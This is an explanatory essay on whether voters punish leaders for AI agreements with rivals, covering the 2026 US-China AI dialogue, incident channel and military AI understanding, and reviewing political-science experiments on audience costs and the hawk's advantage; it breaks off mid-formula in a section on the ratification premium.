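# Do Voters Punish Leaders for Cooperating with Rivals on AI?

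## What it means to punish a leader for cooperation, and what has been agreed on AI

Countries that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) also share some of its dangers, such as serious accidents or the theft of powerful models by criminals. One way to handle those dangers is an AI agreement, which here means any commitment between states about AI, from regular talks to binding limits on what either side may build or use in war. The United States and China, which lead the world in AI, began making such commitments to each other in 2026. Leaders need the rival's consent to make an agreement, and they often expect voters at home to hold it against them.

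Suppose an American president signs an agreement with China under which both countries stop training AI models above a certain size. Some people might think less of the president, and some of them might vote differently. The approval penalty is the fall in a leader's approval that an action causes, compared with what the leader's approval would have been without it. If the president's approval was 44% before signing and 41% a month later, the penalty is not necessarily three points, because petrol prices may have gone up in the same month. The penalty is also a net figure, so if the agreement makes 5% of the public stop approving of the president and another 4% start, the penalty is one point.

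### From dislike of China to a lost vote

A voter can dislike the rival, oppose the agreement, think less of the leader who signed it, or vote differently. Each can occur without the others and requires its own kind of evidence, though people who discuss this question often treat them as the same thing.

Dislike is the easiest to measure, because pollsters can ask whether people have a favourable view of China, but the answers are a weak guide to what people think of an agreement. Governments mostly negotiate arms control with countries they distrust, and a voter may want inspectors in Chinese data centres because they expect China to cheat. Semafor described a similar mixture of views among the people who debated the planned AI talks in Washington: some saw value in a channel but were wary of trusting China, others thought a dialogue could backfire, and the two groups did not divide along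 party lines.

A poll can show that most people oppose an agreement without showing that they would think less of the leader who signed it. Many opponents will already have disapproved of the leader, so they have no approval to withdraw. Others will dislike the agreement but forgive it because they like the leader for other reasons. To measure a penalty, researchers have to compare opinions of the leader between people who believe the leader signed and similar people who believe the leader did not.

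Votes are even further removed, because they depend on salience, meaning how much an issue weighs in a person's vote, as well as on which side the person takes. Someone can think the agreement was a mistake and still vote on the cost of living. The relevant evidence is election results, or surveys that interview the same voters before and after the event. Political institutions matter too. The US Constitution bars Donald Trump from a third term, so any electoral penalty for his dealings with China would fall on other Republicans. Xi Jinping faces no contested national election, so a penalty in China would have to take some other form, such as lower trust in the leadership.

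A hypothetical example shows how few of the voters who dislike a rival can end up changing their vote. Suppose that of 100 voters, 70 dislike China's government, and 40 of those oppose the agreement. Twenty-five of the 40 already disapproved of the president. Among the other 15, six now think worse of the president, and two switch to the other party. An adviser who looked only at the 70 would badly overestimate the danger. But because each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other, the two switches move the margin by four points, which is enough to decide many American elections.

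### Three things voters might object to

Voters might object to cooperation itself, seeing any deal with China as weak or wrong, whatever its terms and whoever signs it.

Voters might instead object to a broken promise. A president who vowed to win the AI race and then accepts limits on it looks inconsistent or incompetent, even to people who don't object to the limits. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the penalty a leader faces for making a public threat or commitment and then not carrying it out.

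Or they might object to failure: China signs and cheats, or an American official uses the emergency line and nobody in Beijing picks up.

A president's best course depends on what voters are punishing. If they dislike cooperation itself, a president can avoid the penalty only by refusing to sign. If they dislike broken promises, a president can promise less in advance or present the agreement as part of winning. If they dislike failure, inspection and enforcement help protect the president politically, and the penalty may not come until a successor is in office.

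Real cases tend to mix the causes of a leader's lost support. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). If he signed limits on AI development and his approval then fell, it would be unclear from the fall alone whether his supporters objected to the limits or to the reversal.

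### What the two governments announced in 2026

Formal US-China talks on AI risks lapsed after May 2024, though the two governments agreed later that year that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks when Trump visited China in May 2026.

The first detailed commitments came with Xi's state visit to the United States on September 23–25. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), listed an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House described both in nearly identical wording, according to passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), except that it called AI "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred name for it. The White House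 said both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese ministry still used "AI".

CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com.

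On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a speech in New York about what would follow. The dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

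Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews, in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also reached an understanding about military AI. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said both that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version may be narrower, since it might not cover a drone picking a single target, as the first would.

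The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes no such understanding. In it, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Neither government has published a definition of a "major" operation, or said whether being "involved" requires an officer to approve each strike or only to switch the system on. After the September summit, Berkowitz wrote, it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

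Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Whatever he intended, a government that wanted to avoid being accused of breaking a promise would talk this way.

### Why support for one form of cooperation does not carry over to another

"Cooperating with China on AI" can mean at least six things, and they ask very different sacrifices of the United States.

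| Form of cooperation | What the United States would give up or risk | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Very little, beyond the chance that China uses them to stall | Dialogue established |
| Incident channel | Having to tell a rival about its own accidents | Agreed in September, with no public rules for its use |
| Military limits | Some speed and freedom of action in war | An understanding on human involvement, as Bessent described it |
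| Limits on development | Possibly its lead, and income for its companies | None announced |
| Shared research | Knowledge that could also improve Chinese models | Exchange of testing methods planned |
| Chip sales | Part of its advantage in computing power | Licensed sales of some chips, with tighter rules on others |

A voter can favour an incident channel because it requires almost no sacrifice and reject limits on development because they might require a great deal. Another voter, who fears AI more than China, may want binding limits and see talks as a way to delay them. A voter who welcomes military limits, believing that no sane government wants a machine to start a war, has not expressed a view on commercial AI. Tsinghua University's CISS, a research centre in Beijing, also treats military risk and civilian cooperation as separate subjects. On military risk, it considers a complete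 ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends looking for red lines that both sides can accept.

Chip sales are the most awkward item in the table, because they help China directly and some people see them as the concession needed to get everything else. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* sets out the disagreement. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening export controls in exchange for a safety pact. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA Group, argues that publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft and loopholes will make technical dialogue harder. The Trump administration has so far kept export controls separate from the safety talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that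 Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. A voter who likes the safety pact but hates the chip sales would have to judge Mallaby's bargain as a whole, and separate poll questions about the pact and the sales would not show which way that voter would go.

The commitments made in 2026 all require little sacrifice. The United States has promised to talk, to pass on warnings and, according to Bessent, to keep humans involved in military decisions. If voters don't object to these promises, that will be weak evidence of how they would react to a halt in training large models.

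### How researchers measure a penalty

A poll can estimate how many people hold a view on a given date and, if repeated, show whether that number is changing, but it cannot by itself show what caused the view. The results also depend on how the question is worded, particularly when people have thought little about the subject, as is the case for most voters with AI agreements.

A vignette experiment tests whether a leader's decision causes approval to change. Researchers write two versions of a short story about a leader that differ in one detail, and randomly assign people to read one of them. Half might read that a president signed an AI agreement with China, and half that the president turned it down. Everyone then rates the president. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in their politics, age and everything else, so a gap in approval larger than chance would produce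 must come from the detail that changed. If 1,000 people read each version, and 52% approve of the president who refused and 47% of the president who signed, the estimated penalty is five points, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points either way. The true penalty could be close to zero or close to ten points, which is why detecting a small penalty requires a large sample.

The penalty an experiment finds depends as much on the comparison as on the sample. Voters may rate a president who signs an agreement below one who held out for better terms but above one who walked away and set off an arms race, so two careful experiments can report different penalties for the same act.

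With more versions of the story, a researcher can separate the causes of a penalty. Four groups would be enough to isolate the effect of a broken promise. In a made-up example, two groups read about a president who never promised anything about the AI race, and approval is 50% if the president refuses the agreement and 47% if the president signs it. The other two read about a president who promised to beat China, and approval is 52% after a refusal and 43% after a signature. Cooperation lowers approval by three points without the promise and nine with it, so breaking the promise accounts for the extra six. Further groups could be told that China kept the agreement or broke it. If the story leaves out the outcome, many readers will assume that China cheats and will rate the president lower for a failure the researcher never mentioned.

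A conjoint experiment is better suited to studying the terms of an agreement. Each person sees two proposed agreements side by side and picks one. The agreements vary at random in features such as whether inspectors visit data centres and how long companies must pause their work. Across thousands of choices, the researcher compares how often people picked agreements with inspections and how often they picked those without. If the figures are 56% and 44%, inspections raise an agreement's chance of being picked by 12 percentage points. This method cannot show whether the public wants any agreement at all, because people have to choose one of the two, so the average proposal wins half the time even if everybody detests both. Some researchers therefore also ask people to rate each agreement.

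All of these methods record answers to a survey. An experiment can ask people how they would vote, but they answer minutes after reading about a single issue, with no opposition politician attacking the agreement and no other news competing for their attention. Approval ratings and election results after real summits avoid that problem, but they could also reflect other influences, such as petrol prices, and nobody can observe the same month without the summit to separate the effects.

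## Experiments on leaders who make threats and back down

Most of what researchers know about approval penalties comes from studies of military crises. Since the 1990s, political scientists have argued over whether voters punish a leader who threatens a rival and then does nothing. Their work bears on AI because a president who promises to beat China and then accepts limits on AI is also backing down from tough words.

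### Why a penalty could help a leader

The debate began with a puzzle about bluffing that James Fearon tried to solve in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). When two states want the same territory, each government knows how far it would go to get it, but the other can only guess, and both have a reason to exaggerate. If threats carry no penalty, they don't show whether a government would fight, because one with no intention of fighting can make the same threat as one that means it.

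Fearon answered that making a threat can hurt a leader when voters are watching. In his model, two leaders confront each other in public, and at each moment each can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the confrontation goes on.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a leader counts giving up the territory as a loss of 4 and fighting for it as a loss of 10. With no audience, the leader gives it up. After a public threat, the loss from giving it up rises to 4 plus an audience cost *a*, so the leader prefers to fight once *a* is greater than 6. A leader who is unwilling to fight will try to stop before that point, so continued escalation is a sign of being serious. A leader who goes past it has a reason to fight that did not exist when the crisis began. If the other side can see this and still prefers backing down to fighting,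 it should give in. If both leaders go past that point, they fight a war over territory that neither thought worth a war at the start.

Fearon expected democracies to do well in such contests because their voters can remove a leader who retreats. This penalty helps a leader in a crisis but hurts one who later wants to compromise.

All of this depends on voters punishing leaders who back down. This penalty, called an audience cost, is hard to observe in the historical record, and some researchers have called it the "dark matter" of political science. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) explain in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* that if the penalty were large enough to see, leaders would anticipate it and never back down.

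### The size of the penalty in surveys

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided the problem by randomly assigning Americans in an online survey to read different versions of a story about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In the other, the president threatens to use force against the invader but doesn't follow through. The invader wins in both versions and no American troops fight, so the versions differ only in the threat. Tomz also varied the invader's motives and military strength and what the United States had at stake, to see whether the penalty for backing down depended on them.

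People disapproved more of the president who made the empty threat than of the one who stayed out, across a wide range of these conditions. Disapproval was stronger if the president backed out after fighting had begun, but backing down after a show of force, before any fighting, drew no more disapproval than backing down after a spoken threat alone. Tomz also asked people to explain their disapproval, and they tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility and general incompetence. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) is sceptical of the whole theory but accepts that these answers fitted it.

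Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, ran two larger experiments with a similar story and compared the penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war, which Tomz had not done. They also tested two kinds of threat by the president, a vague one that the United States would "not tolerate" the invasion and a specific one that the US military would protect the smaller country.

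| What the president did | Approval, 2006 experiment | Approval, 2008 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Said the US would stay out, and stayed out | 40% | 35% |
| Made a vague threat, then backed down | 25% | Not tested |
| Made a specific threat, then backed down | 16% | 24% |
| Made a specific threat, then fought and lost | Not tested | 40% |
| Made a specific threat, then fought and won | Not tested | 55% |

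The stories differed slightly between the two years, so it is better to compare figures within a column than across columns. In 2006, backing down from the specific threat lowered the president's approval by 24 points, with a margin of error of four or five points, and backing down from the vague one lowered it by about 15. In 2008, a president who had made the specific threat had higher approval after losing a war in which more than 4,000 American soldiers died than after backing down. Approval was highest for a president whose threat made the invader withdraw without a fight.

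The audience cost of backing down from a threat was about the same for Republican and Democratic presidents. Party did affect how people judged a president who had simply stayed out. Among independents, 65% disapproved when that president was a Democrat and 23% when he was a Republican. Only 47 independents read those versions, so the true gap could be much smaller, but it is an early sign of the advantage that hawks may have in making peace. Support from the other party in Congress added nine points to the approval of a Democratic president who stayed out and two points to that of a Republican who did.

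*Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) tested whether Trump, with his loyal supporters, is an exception. It reports an audience-cost experiment, run between his election in 2016 and his inauguration, in which the story named Trump, Barack Obama or just "the President". Republicans and Democrats penalised Trump equally for an empty threat. He had not yet governed, though, and his voters have since had many chances to get used to him changing his mind.

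### Splitting the penalty in two

In all these comparisons, the president who backs down has done two things that the other president has not: made a threat, and failed to carry it out. A voter might object to either. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the two objections, which takes a third group of people, who read about a president who makes the threat and carries it out. Call approval of the president who stays out *A*, approval of the one who threatens and backs down *B*, and approval of the one who threatens and follows through *C*. Then:

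- Audience cost = *A* − *B*
- Belligerence cost = *A* − *C*
- Inconsistency cost = *C* − *B*

The belligerence cost is the penalty for having threatened force in the first place, and the inconsistency cost is the penalty for not keeping one's word. They add up to the whole audience cost, because *C* cancels out. Here is a made-up country in which half the voters are hawks and half are doves:

| | Stays out (*A*) | Follows through (*C*) | Backs down (*B*) | Belligerence cost | Inconsistency cost | Audience cost |
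|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 44% | 54% | 24% | −10 | 30 | 20 |
| Doves | 60% | 42% | 40% | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Everyone | 52% | 48% | 32% | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Only hawks care much about whether presidents keep their word. They like the threat (hence the negative belligerence cost) and are angry when nothing comes of it. Doves never wanted the threat, and whether the president carries it out makes almost no difference to them. An experiment that compared only the president who stays out with the one who backs down would miss this difference, because it would find a 20-point penalty in both groups.

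Real hawks and doves differ in the same direction, but less neatly. Hawks worry that inconsistency will damage the country's reputation, while doves worry at least as much about the damage from belligerence. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the earlier experiments may have exaggerated how much people care about inconsistency, and that a leader's penalty depends heavily on who supports them.

A weakness of the split is that *C* includes whatever people think of the war that follows. Applied to Trager and Vavreck's 2008 experiment, the formulas give a belligerence cost of −5 points and an inconsistency cost of 16 if the war is lost, but −20 and 31 if it is won. The audience cost is 11 points in both cases, and the president broke the same promise in the same words. So the inconsistency cost partly measures how attractive the alternative to backing down looked.

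### Do voters care about consistency at all?

Another experiment tested whether Americans punish an empty threat because it damages their own country's reputation. If so, they should not mind when a foreign leader makes one. Some Americans read the usual story about a US president, and others read it about the leader of a named foreign state. Readers marked down the foreign leader for backing down as well, according to *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), the researchers' account on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. The published version, *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), attributes most of the penalty to people seeing a leader who threatens and then backs down as incompetent.

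If voters valued consistency for its own sake, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Levy and colleagues reported in 2015 that they did, though less than for a broken threat. Other researchers repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021 and again found a penalty for the broken threat, but none for the broken promise to stay out (*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, 2022). Voters seem to punish leaders more for being less tough than promised than for being tougher.

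Only one of these studies concerned a signed agreement. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, told some people that their leader's trade policy would break an international agreement. Only people without an opinion on trade held this against the leader, while those who already had a view, for or against, reacted little. Most voters have no settled opinion about AI agreements, so they may respond to a charge of inconsistency. But voters who already want limits on AI are unlikely to mind much that the president once opposed such limits.

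### Excuses and vague words

Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested how people react when a president justifies backing down by citing new information that has made the threat unwise. In an early version of the study, as Snyder and Borghard summarise it, this shrank the penalty dramatically. Snyder and Borghard also give a real example. The Reagan administration believed that the Soviet Union was sending MiG fighters to Nicaragua, and it dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that this was false.

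Other excuses have had mixed results. In Trager and Vavreck's experiment, the president said that using force was not in US interests at the time and that diplomacy would get the invader out, but this did not reduce the penalty. Evers and colleagues found that both Trump and Obama could reduce it by saying that backing down was in America's interest. The two excuses are so similar that it is hard to say why only one worked. It is safer to conclude that a president who changes policy is better off if he can point to a change in the facts.

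A leader can also reduce or avoid the penalty for backing down by being vague from the start. In Trager and Vavreck's experiment, leaders lost less support for abandoning a vague threat than a specific one, but they still lost 15 points. In a later experiment, about a crisis between the United States and North Korea, a vague threat seemed to carry no penalty. That experiment tested the "commitment trap", which the political scientist Scott Sagan proposed in 2000. Sagan feared that if a president hinted at nuclear retaliation against a chemical attack and the attack came anyway, the president would feel forced to use nuclear weapons to avoid looking weak.

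The researchers showed 1,001 Americans social media posts by a fictional President Smith. In one version, Smith only announced that a North Korean chemical attack was coming. In another, Smith promised an overwhelming response with every military option open, and in a third, Smith threatened to use the nuclear arsenal. In the scenario, North Korea then attacked Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and Smith retaliated with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

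Among people who read about the conventional response, Smith's approval was no lower after the vague threat than after no threat, but it was significantly lower after the explicit threat. After the vague threat, people disapproved more if Smith used nuclear weapons than if Smith did not. People did understand the vague threat as a nuclear one. In a follow-up with 151 people, those who read the vague threat thought a nuclear response was about as likely as those who read the explicit threat did.

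This president did not really back down, since he still attacked North Korea with conventional weapons, and that may be why the vague threat hurt him less than it hurt the president in Trager and Vavreck's scenario. In both experiments, the more precisely a leader had said what would happen, the more it hurt the leader to do something else.

### The objection from history

Snyder and Borghard think that these penalties rarely matter outside surveys. They searched the crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state for one in which the public opposed using force, the leader threatened it anyway, and the public then punished the leader for backing down. Only such a case would clearly separate a penalty for inconsistency from the anger of voters who had wanted to fight all along. They found no clear example. They also studied the Suez crisis of 1956 because it involved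 an unusually clear ultimatum. Britain backed down, and by their account the public did not punish the government for it.

One reason is that leaders seldom make the kind of threat that appears in the experiments. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises, which Snyder and Borghard cite, found no cases in which a leader used a threat to create a new commitment. Leaders preferred to warn of "grave consequences" and leave the details open. When they did commit themselves, the public had often already taken a hard line. In 1898, when Britain and France nearly fought over Fashoda on the upper Nile, Prime Minister Salisbury published his hard-line correspondence only after the British public and some of his cabinet had demanded that he stand firm.

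Another reason is that the rival may not notice audience costs, which can only make a threat believable if the rival knows about them. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave little thought to American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis.

Defenders of the theory reply that it predicts the absence of punished leaders, since leaders who expect a penalty avoid it. Snyder and Borghard answer that this goes too far, because leaders are sometimes caught bluffing and researchers can examine what happened to them. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tried to resolve the disagreement by building a model of repeated disputes in which governments anticipate the penalty. They used it to estimate individual countries' audience costs from their actual behaviour.

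There is now some survey evidence on whether rivals notice audience costs. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign leader who threatens a US military base and then does nothing. Respondents expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 points lower than if there had been no threat, and they expected about the same drop in a dictatorship as in a democracy. So ordinary people on the receiving end of a threat understand audience costs when a survey asks about them, but this doesn't show whether a leader like Khrushchev did.

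Public threats with deadlines are also more common in trade than in war. *Trade Rage* opens with a president who put off a tariff increase until March and then extended that deadline indefinitely. If leaders can do this repeatedly, either the penalty is smaller than the experiments suggest or they have decided it is worth accepting.

The historical critique suggests that few voters encounter an empty threat as plainly as survey participants do, though it does not show that the experiments are wrong about what people think when they read of one. In the surveys, the broken threat is nearly the only thing people know about the president, and Snyder and Borghard doubt that news coverage would make it so prominent. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), reran a range of political survey experiments and found that whether a scenario was hypothetical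 made little difference, but that adding context made the effects smaller. The figures of 15 and 24 points are therefore probably closer to the most a leader could lose than to what a leader should expect to lose.

### What this means for a president who signs an AI agreement

The closest equivalent to an empty threat in AI policy is a promise to win, such as Trump's talk of beating China. If he accepted limits on AI development, opponents could accuse him of backing down. The evidence above suggests that this would hurt him most among hawks, who liked the promise, and that it would hurt him less if he could point to something new, such as a serious accident or an alarming test result. Because "beating China" has no date or agreed measure, he could also sign an agreement and maintain that America was still winning. That would be much harder if he had pledged never to accept any limit on American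 AI.

The size of the penalty is harder to predict, because breaking a promise to win a technological race differs from abandoning a country to an invader. In the standard experiments, the president who backs down gets nothing and the rival gets everything it wanted. An AI agreement would limit China too, and many voters might see that as a concession by China, the outcome Trager and Vavreck found most popular.

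The audience cost measures the gap between two presidents who both let the invader win, one of whom had promised otherwise. Neither president negotiates or signs anything, so the gap is not a penalty for cooperating. An adviser therefore can't use a 24-point audience cost to estimate how much voters would punish a president who signed an agreement with China but had never promised to win.

The results were quite different in an experiment where the president does make a deal with a rival. Gottfried and Trager (2016), in *A Preference for War*, asked Americans about a dispute with Russia over resource-rich territory in the Arctic, and varied how much of it the United States ended up with. Approval of the president was highest when the two countries split the territory equally, and it fell if the United States negotiated for more than half. Moving from 30% to 50% of the territory mattered far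 more to people than moving from nothing to 30%. Hostile language from the Russian leader made them less willing to accept a share below half, and it raised approval by 18 points for a president who fought and won.

Voters can see what half of a territory is, but they would have to rely on somebody else to tell them whether an agreement on computing power or model testing was fair. A boastful speech in Beijing could make the same terms look like a defeat.

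## Experiments on hawks and doves who offer cooperation to a rival

In 1972 Richard Nixon, a president with a long record of anti-communism, went to Beijing and began to mend relations with communist China. The visit gave rise to the saying "only Nixon could go to China", which suggests that a hawk (a leader known for favouring confrontation with rivals) can make peace with less political damage than a dove (a leader known for favouring compromise). Researchers call this the hawk's advantage. If it extends to AI, a hawk would lose less approval than a dove for signing an agreement with China.

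### Why voters might trust a hawk's offer

Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, attribute the hawk's advantage to voters' limited information. Most voters lack the specialist advice a government gets, so they have to judge a proposed deal partly by who proposes it. When a dove proposes one, they can't tell whether the rival has become easier to deal with or the dove just likes deals. A hawk would rather avoid deals, so a hawk's proposal is better evidence that circumstances have changed.

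Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there are 100 possible deals with a rival, 50 good for the country and 50 bad, that voters can't tell apart. A dovish president would back all 50 good deals and 40 of the bad ones, while a hawkish president would back 40 good deals and 10 bad ones.

| Who backs the deal | Good deals backed | Bad deals backed | Chance that a backed deal is good |
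|---|---|---|---|
| The dove | 50 | 40 | 50 ÷ 90 = 56% |
| The hawk | 40 | 10 | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |
| Both | 40 | 8 | 40 ÷ 48 = 83% |

Before the dove or the hawk takes a position, voters think a deal has a 50% chance of being good. The hawk's support raises that estimate much more than the dove's, which barely changes it. The last row applies if the two judge deals independently, so that the hawk still backs only a fifth of the bad deals that the dove has backed. A dove who gets an independent hawk to vouch for a deal is therefore about as convincing as a hawk alone.

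Voters learn more from a dove's rejection of a deal than from a hawk's. This dove never turns down a good deal, so any deal it refuses must be bad, whereas a deal that the hawk refuses still has a 20% chance of being good. Doves who call for toughness are persuasive for the same reason. Colin Powell's 2003 speech to the United Nations, making the case against Iraq, was persuasive because people saw him as a relative dove.

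The hawk's advantage in the example also depends on what voters think he wants. Suppose they suspect that a hawkish president wants a historic summit for its own sake, and expect him to back 30 of the 50 bad deals instead of 10. His support then raises the chance that a deal is good to only 57% (40 ÷ 70), which leaves him almost no advantage over the dove.

In the mathematical model in a 1995 draft by Cukierman and Tommasi, each voter's ideal policy is *c* + *γ*, where *c* is the voter's own taste for toughness and *γ* is the state of the world, which only the government can see. Their example is Israelis deciding how much land to trade for peace. People differ in how much they would give up, but if a given amount of land becomes more likely to bring peace, *γ* falls and everyone is willing to give up more. The governing party's ideal policy also moves with *γ*, but it includes the party's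 ideology and the results of its internal quarrels, which voters cannot fully observe. When the government proposes a softer policy than usual, voters have to guess how much of the change comes from *γ* and how much from the party.

Moderately dovish policies are therefore still more likely to come from doves, who want them more, and only drastic ones are more likely to come from hawks. Cukierman and Tommasi expect such reversals when the change is large and rare, when the government needs majority support for it, and when the public has to decide before seeing the results.

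A hawk may also gain just by looking moderate. Goldfien, in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, credits this point to the political scientist Kenneth Schultz, who argued in 2005 that diplomacy moves the leader of a hawkish party towards the centre, which may appeal to the median voter. A dove who seeks peace moves away from the centre and risks looking like a pacifist. On this account, voters could reward the hawk even if they learned nothing about the deal.

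### The hawk's advantage in surveys

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested whether Americans judge hawks and doves differently. In April and May 2017, they surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens about a fictional president in 2027 who faced a dispute with China over the Arctic.

Blair and Schwartz (2021), in *The Gendered Peace Premium*, later repeated the experiment with nearly the same wording. Their hawkish president favours military solutions and "will not shy away from using force". The dovish one favours diplomacy and would use force only as a last resort. Either could be a Republican or a Democrat. In the scenario, China's military is as strong as America's, and both countries have thousands of troops in the Arctic. The president announces that getting China to cooperate is important. In the conciliatory version, the president then withdraws a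 third of US forces from the region and cancels planned exercises. In the other, the president keeps the forces there and goes ahead with the exercises.

Mattes and Weeks asked people whether they approved of the president, then told them how China had responded and asked again. In an article for general readers, Mattes and Weeks (2018) reported that conciliation raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points and of a hawkish one by 12, a 23-point advantage for the hawk.

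Public reaction depended only partly on how China responded. If China took advantage of the withdrawal, people penalised both presidents, but the dove significantly more. If China responded in kind, the dove still paid a penalty, but the hawk became more popular than if he had left the troops in place. That was the only case in which making peace improved a president's approval.

The survey also asked people why they held these opinions, and the answers supported both explanations above. People were more confident that conciliation was in the national interest when it came from a hawk, and they were more likely to think that a hawk who tried it was a moderate.

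The 23 points are the difference between two changes in disapproval, not the gap in popularity between a hawk and a dove who both withdraw troops. In an invented example, disapproval of the hawk is 45% if he keeps the troops in place and 57% if he withdraws them, while disapproval of the dove is 30% if he keeps them and 65% if he withdraws them. The dove who withdraws is only eight points worse off than the hawk who does. The other 15 points arise because the dove is more popular than the hawk when both keep the troops in place. Voters may like a dove who stands firm for the same reason that they tolerate a hawk who compromises.

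The estimate is also imprecise. Each combination of president and policy had about 300 readers, so the margin of error is about 11 points either way. In Blair and Schwartz's version, with 2,141 Americans in 2020 and 2021, the hawk's advantage was 12.8 points. The average of the two experiments, weighted by size, is about 16 points. After a successful gesture, the hawk's advantage in Blair and Schwartz's experiment was only 3.9 points, and an advantage that small could be due to chance.

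In these scenarios, the president gives something up before China has promised anything. Many people who dislike a one-sided withdrawal would accept a mutual one, and Gottfried and Trager's respondents liked an even split with Russia best. The 12-point and 35-point penalties are therefore better estimates of how voters react to a one-sided concession than of how they would react to a signed agreement.

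### When voters don't know whether a leader is a hawk

Survey respondents know whether the president is a hawk or a dove because the researchers tell them, but real voters often don't know. Blair and Schwartz cite a 2014 YouGov poll on Hillary Clinton, who had already been a senator and secretary of state. About a third of Americans thought she was a hawk, a third thought the opposite and a third weren't sure.

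When a leader has no clear record, voters may rely on other cues, such as the leader's sex. Many people assume women are more inclined towards peace, so Blair and Schwartz suspected that voters would treat a woman who made a peace offer much as they treat a dove. In August 2021 they gave 892 Americans the Arctic story without saying whether the president was a hawk or a dove, and varied whether the president was called, for instance, Eric or Erica Richards. The penalty for conciliation was 11.6 points larger for women than for men. Participants were less likely to think that a woman who withdrew troops had chosen the best strategy, and the gap in perceived competence was larger, at 17 points. Once participants learned that China had withdrawn too, the difference between male and female presidents almost disappeared.

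In the larger experiment, where respondents knew the president's type, there was no clear overall penalty for women. Among supporters of the other party, though, women still lost about nine points more than men. This evidence is shaky. In one experiment Republican respondents marked women down, while in the other it was mainly Democrats, who judged Republican women harshly. Blair and Schwartz found the second result somewhat surprising and left the reasons to future research. Because the pattern switched parties between the two surveys, it may just be noise. The overall gap of 11.6 points is also close to the smallest that a sample of 892 could detect.

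A president's party was a poor proxy for a reputation as a hawk or dove. In both of Blair and Schwartz's experiments, respondents punished Democratic presidents slightly more than Republican ones for making peace, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Mattes and Weeks had also found no clear overall advantage for Republicans.

If voters trust hawks more, doves might act tough first and make peace later. Blair and Schwartz think a clear hawkish reputation could protect a woman who later seeks peace. It is less certain that toughness wins votes in the first place. *No Love for Doves?* (2017) tested the common advice that Democrats should take more hawkish positions, using fictional candidates and survey data from the 2008 and 2012 elections, and the results contradicted that advice.

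### The price a dove pays in the Senate

Doves do sign agreements with rivals, and some of those agreements survive. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain this by looking at senators instead of voters. They argue that a dove can get an arms control treaty approved by winning the endorsement of a respected hawk, usually in exchange for extra military spending on things the treaty doesn't cover. They call this concession the ratification premium. They write that Hubert Humphrey, who was more dovish than Nixon, could also have gone to China if he had won in 1968, "but his ticket would have been more expensive".

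Their model starts from the choice between military spending and everything else. If a country spends a share *m* of its resources on the military and its rival spends *r*, a politician in that country values the outcome at

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* ÷ (*m* + *r*)

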